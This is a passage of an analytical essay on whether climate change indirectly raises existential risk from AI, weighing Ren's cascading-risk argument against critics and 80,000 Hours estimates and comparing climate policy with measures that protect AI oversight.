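The larger problem is that the revised estimate applies a number for great-power war to climate change. That would be right only if climate change contributed as much to existential risk as war does. If climate change instead made great-power war a tenth more likely, its contribution by that route would be a tenth of a tenth of the total risk, or about 1 in 600. Even this seems high, because the great powers' most dangerous disputes have little to do with the climate.

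### A chain or a network

A commenter whom Ren addresses as Thomas made the most detailed criticism of the argument. He doubted that scarcity causes long wars or that instability leads to more autonomous weapons. He wrote that the United States has used Predator drones since 1995, through several rises and falls in extremism, because they work. He thought the share of its budget an army spends on such weapons matters more than how militarised the world is, and that most terrorist groups could not develop advanced ones. On the argument's last step, he said companies already have strong economic reasons to build AI that pursues goals, with or without a war.

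Thomas calculated that if someone is 70 per cent confident about the direction of each of the three steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of being right about all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

The meaning of the 34 per cent depends on what happens when a step is wrong. If a wrong step has no effect, there is a 34 per cent chance that climate change influences AI risk by this route. But if a wrong step runs in the opposite direction, as when instability makes a government too poor to buy weapons, two reversals cancel out. The chance that the whole chain raises the risk is then about 53 per cent, which is barely better than even, although each step looked fairly convincing.

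The effect can shrink along the causal chain even if each step affects the next in the expected direction. Suppose climate change raises group conflict by 10 per cent, roughly the top of the latest range that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project for 2050, and each later step changes by a fifth as much as the one before. Work on autonomous weapons then grows by 2 per cent and the risk from AI by 0.4 per cent. If that risk started at 5 per cent, it would rise by 0.02 percentage points. If conflict rose by 50 per cent, which their much higher 2013 estimates would allow, the risk from AI would rise by 0.1 points.

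Ren accepted part of the criticism. He called the later steps tenuous, since societies have rarely been under this much strain, and he no longer believed that a weapon exceeding its instructions was the greatest risk. But he argued that a climate shock hits several parts of a network of connected systems at once and spreads from each to the others, rather than moving along a single chain. The danger may therefore be serious even though any one route through the network is unlikely.

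He developed this reply in *Systemic Cascading Risks* (Ren, 2022), where he argues that effective altruists dismiss indirect effects too easily, and summarised it in *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA* (Ren, 2022). The summary gives three ways in which crises could affect AI. More conflict could drive governments to develop military AI, and international tension could make agreements on AI harder to reach. The third is value lock-in. People who build powerful AI during years of scarcity and fear might give it authoritarian aims, and a later, calmer society might be unable to change them. This would be a disaster even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Lock-in raises v in the formula if T includes permanent rule by a few people. It requires the crisis to coincide with the years when developers settle the aims of the most powerful systems.

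Ren is right that multiple routes matter. If ten independent routes each had a 34 per cent chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work. But these routes are not independent, because most start with the same claim that climate damage destabilises governments. Some routes also lower the risk, such as the one from economic ruin to fewer data centres, so adding routes doesn't necessarily raise the total.

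His argument also depends on disturbances growing as they spread. Suppose each disruption causes, on average, r further disruptions of equal size. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the indirect effects double the original shock. If r is 0.9, the total is ten times the original, and at 1 or above the disruption never dies out. Ren's own leading examples suggest that r is usually well below 1. Food prices reached a record after the invasion of Ukraine, for instance, but a year later the UN's index had fallen by about a fifth. (Ren wrote that the war disrupted a third of the world's wheat and barley exports. That is roughly the share that Russia and Ukraine supplied between them, and much of the grain still reached buyers.)

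Another commenter objected that the argument could justify almost anything, even mosquito nets, since they make people healthier and richer, and richer societies cope better with climate change. Ren replied that he meant only effects that grow because of weaknesses in the systems they pass through, and that he was recommending a few specific measures to secure food, water, energy and infrastructure. This narrows the argument, but only if someone can show that climate shocks grow in this way and that the effects of badly priced water, trade barriers or foolish monetary policy do not. Otherwise the totals soon become absurd, since thirty such problems that each added one percentage point to existential risk would together add 30 points, nearly twice Ord's estimate for all causes combined.

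### The dispute over indirect risk

80,000 Hours gave a much lower estimate in 2022, putting the chance that climate change would directly cause human extinction at roughly 1 in 10,000. It guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times higher, or about 1 in 1,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) quotes 80,000 Hours as naming engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war among the threats that climate change could worsen, so the 1 in 1,000 covers more than AI. If it were split equally among those three, AI's share would be about 1 in 3,000. The table above gives almost the same figure, but both are based on guesses, so the match does not confirm either one.

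Johannes Ackva, who directs climate grants at the charity Founders Pledge, objected that nothing supported the ratio of ten. Something with almost no direct effect can still have a large indirect one. Lack of sleep, for example, hardly ever kills a driver by itself, but it causes many crashes. Ackva argued that 80,000 Hours had stated a guess about the most important question too confidently, though he did not claim that the indirect risk was large enough to change the ranking of causes.

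Haydn Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, doubted that anyone could draw a rigorous line between direct and indirect risks. In his example, a heatwave worse than that year's in India and Pakistan ruins harvests and forces people to move, tension between the two countries rises, and someone launches a nuclear weapon by accident.

John Halstead, a researcher who has worked on climate risk for many years, defended the low estimate. He had three main arguments:

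- AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war have much larger direct effects than climate change, so their indirect effects are probably larger too. If many people could make biological weapons, for instance, trade and travel would stop repeatedly and governments might watch everyone.
- The world already lives through food shocks bigger than those that climate change is likely to cause. He said food prices rose by about 200 per cent between 2004 and 2011. The UN's index in fact roughly doubled, a rise of 100 per cent, but that is still a very large shock.
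- The likeliest causes of great-power war are a rising power overtaking an established one, defence commitments to places such as Taiwan, and false alarms about a nuclear attack. Climate change has little influence on any of them.

He replied to Belfield that badly priced water strains relations between India and Pakistan in the same way, and that the literature contains no evidence of climate change causing a war between states.

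Halstead's last two arguments are good reasons to think the indirect risk from climate change is small. The first argument is a reason to rank climate change below AI and pandemics, but it doesn't show whether the indirect risk is ten or a thousand times the direct risk.

The ratio of indirect to direct risk is a poor guide to the size of the indirect risk, as a later revision showed. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2024, puts the direct extinction risk from climate change below 1 in 1,000,000, a hundred times lower than before. If the indirect risk were still at most ten times the direct risk, it would have fallen below 1 in 100,000. But the direct estimate fell mostly because of evidence about whether the whole Earth could become uninhabitable, which has little bearing on whether a drought can distract a regulator.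 80,000 Hours still called the indirect risk real but gave no new number for it.

Halstead's own estimate is about as low. In the book-length study he announced in *climate change and longtermism new book length report*, he put the indirect existential risk from climate change at around 1 in 100,000 and said he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He expects average living standards worldwide to be higher than today's despite the damage, but warns that a significant fraction of the poorer countries that have never had sustained growth may end up worse off than they are now.

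Applying Ren's revised figure of a tenth to Ord's total gives about 1 in 60. The published guesses for all indirect existential risk from climate change therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and whichever is right, the part that concerns AI must be smaller. Halstead's number is easier to defend than Ren's, because large effects on great-power war or AI oversight should have shown up in the evidence. But all of these guesses assume that the effect increases risk, and none subtracts the chance that collapse would stop AI from being developed.

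### Whether climate policy would be a good way to reduce AI risk

Even if the effect is real, it might be a poor reason to choose climate policy over other ways of reducing AI risk. In the first worked example, a policy that eliminated any chance of severe climate damage would lower the risk of takeover from 5.05 to 5 per cent. Better AI safeguards would achieve the same if they cut the takeover risk by a hundredth.

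80,000 Hours reasoned along these lines in 2024 when it moved climate change from its list of the most pressing problems to "other pressing problems", alongside global health. Climate change already attracted about $1.27 trillion a year, roughly ten times the funding for biosecurity, so 80,000 Hours thought one more person or dollar would probably do less good there than on a neglected problem. It also thinks it is usually best to tackle a threat as directly as possible. Someone who fears that climate change will lead to a great-power war could instead work on preventing accidental nuclear launches. Peace between the great powers would also help with climate change, by making it easier to agree on cutting emissions.

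In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours allowed for an exception when many problems share a cause. For example, if a company is losing money in many unrelated ways, its culture may be the cause, and fixing the culture could be more efficient than dealing with each loss separately. 80,000 Hours thought climate change did not fit this pattern, because there seem to be only a few ways for humanity to go extinct.

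Ackva replied that direct work may not be possible. For example, if the outcome of AI development depended entirely on relations between states in 2035, technical research on AI safety would achieve nothing. He offered this as an extreme example, but it is a fair warning against assuming that direct methods always work. It gives little support to climate policy, however, because emissions cuts made now would barely change the temperature by 2035, and funding diplomacy would be a better investment.

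Cutting emissions mostly protects the second half of the century, so if AI becomes dangerous in the 2030s, only measures that help governments withstand the weather they already face could make a difference in time. This is a reason to favour the measures Ren's summary proposes, such as drought monitoring, emergency food supplies and substitutes for vital goods. They would also help in a war or pandemic. Ren says that adaptation receives only about 5 per cent of climate finance, and that in 2021 more than half of the members of the World Meteorological Organization had no drought warning system or an inadequate one.

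Ren first cited Ord as preferring narrow measures because they rely on fewer causal steps, but later corrected this. Ord's reasons were that the main risks now come from particular technologies, which people can target directly, and that few people are doing so.

The most targeted measure would be to protect AI oversight from emergencies. A government could set its AI regulator's budget several years ahead, exempt the regulator's technical staff from transfers to disaster work, and require a new parliamentary vote to extend any emergency power over AI systems. If such rules halved the extra danger in the first example, from a fifth to a tenth, they would remove 0.025 points of risk. Cutting emissions would have to halve the chance of severe damage to achieve the same reduction. The rules would cost far less, and they would work whether the emergency was a flood, a war or a financial crash.

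The usual case for climate policy still holds, because it rests on protecting people from death and poverty caused by heat, hunger and floods. A study that 80,000 Hours cites projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stays at 2.4°C. Compared with those deaths, a change in AI risk of a few hundredths of a percentage point, which could be an increase or a decrease, should have almost no influence on how fast governments cut emissions.
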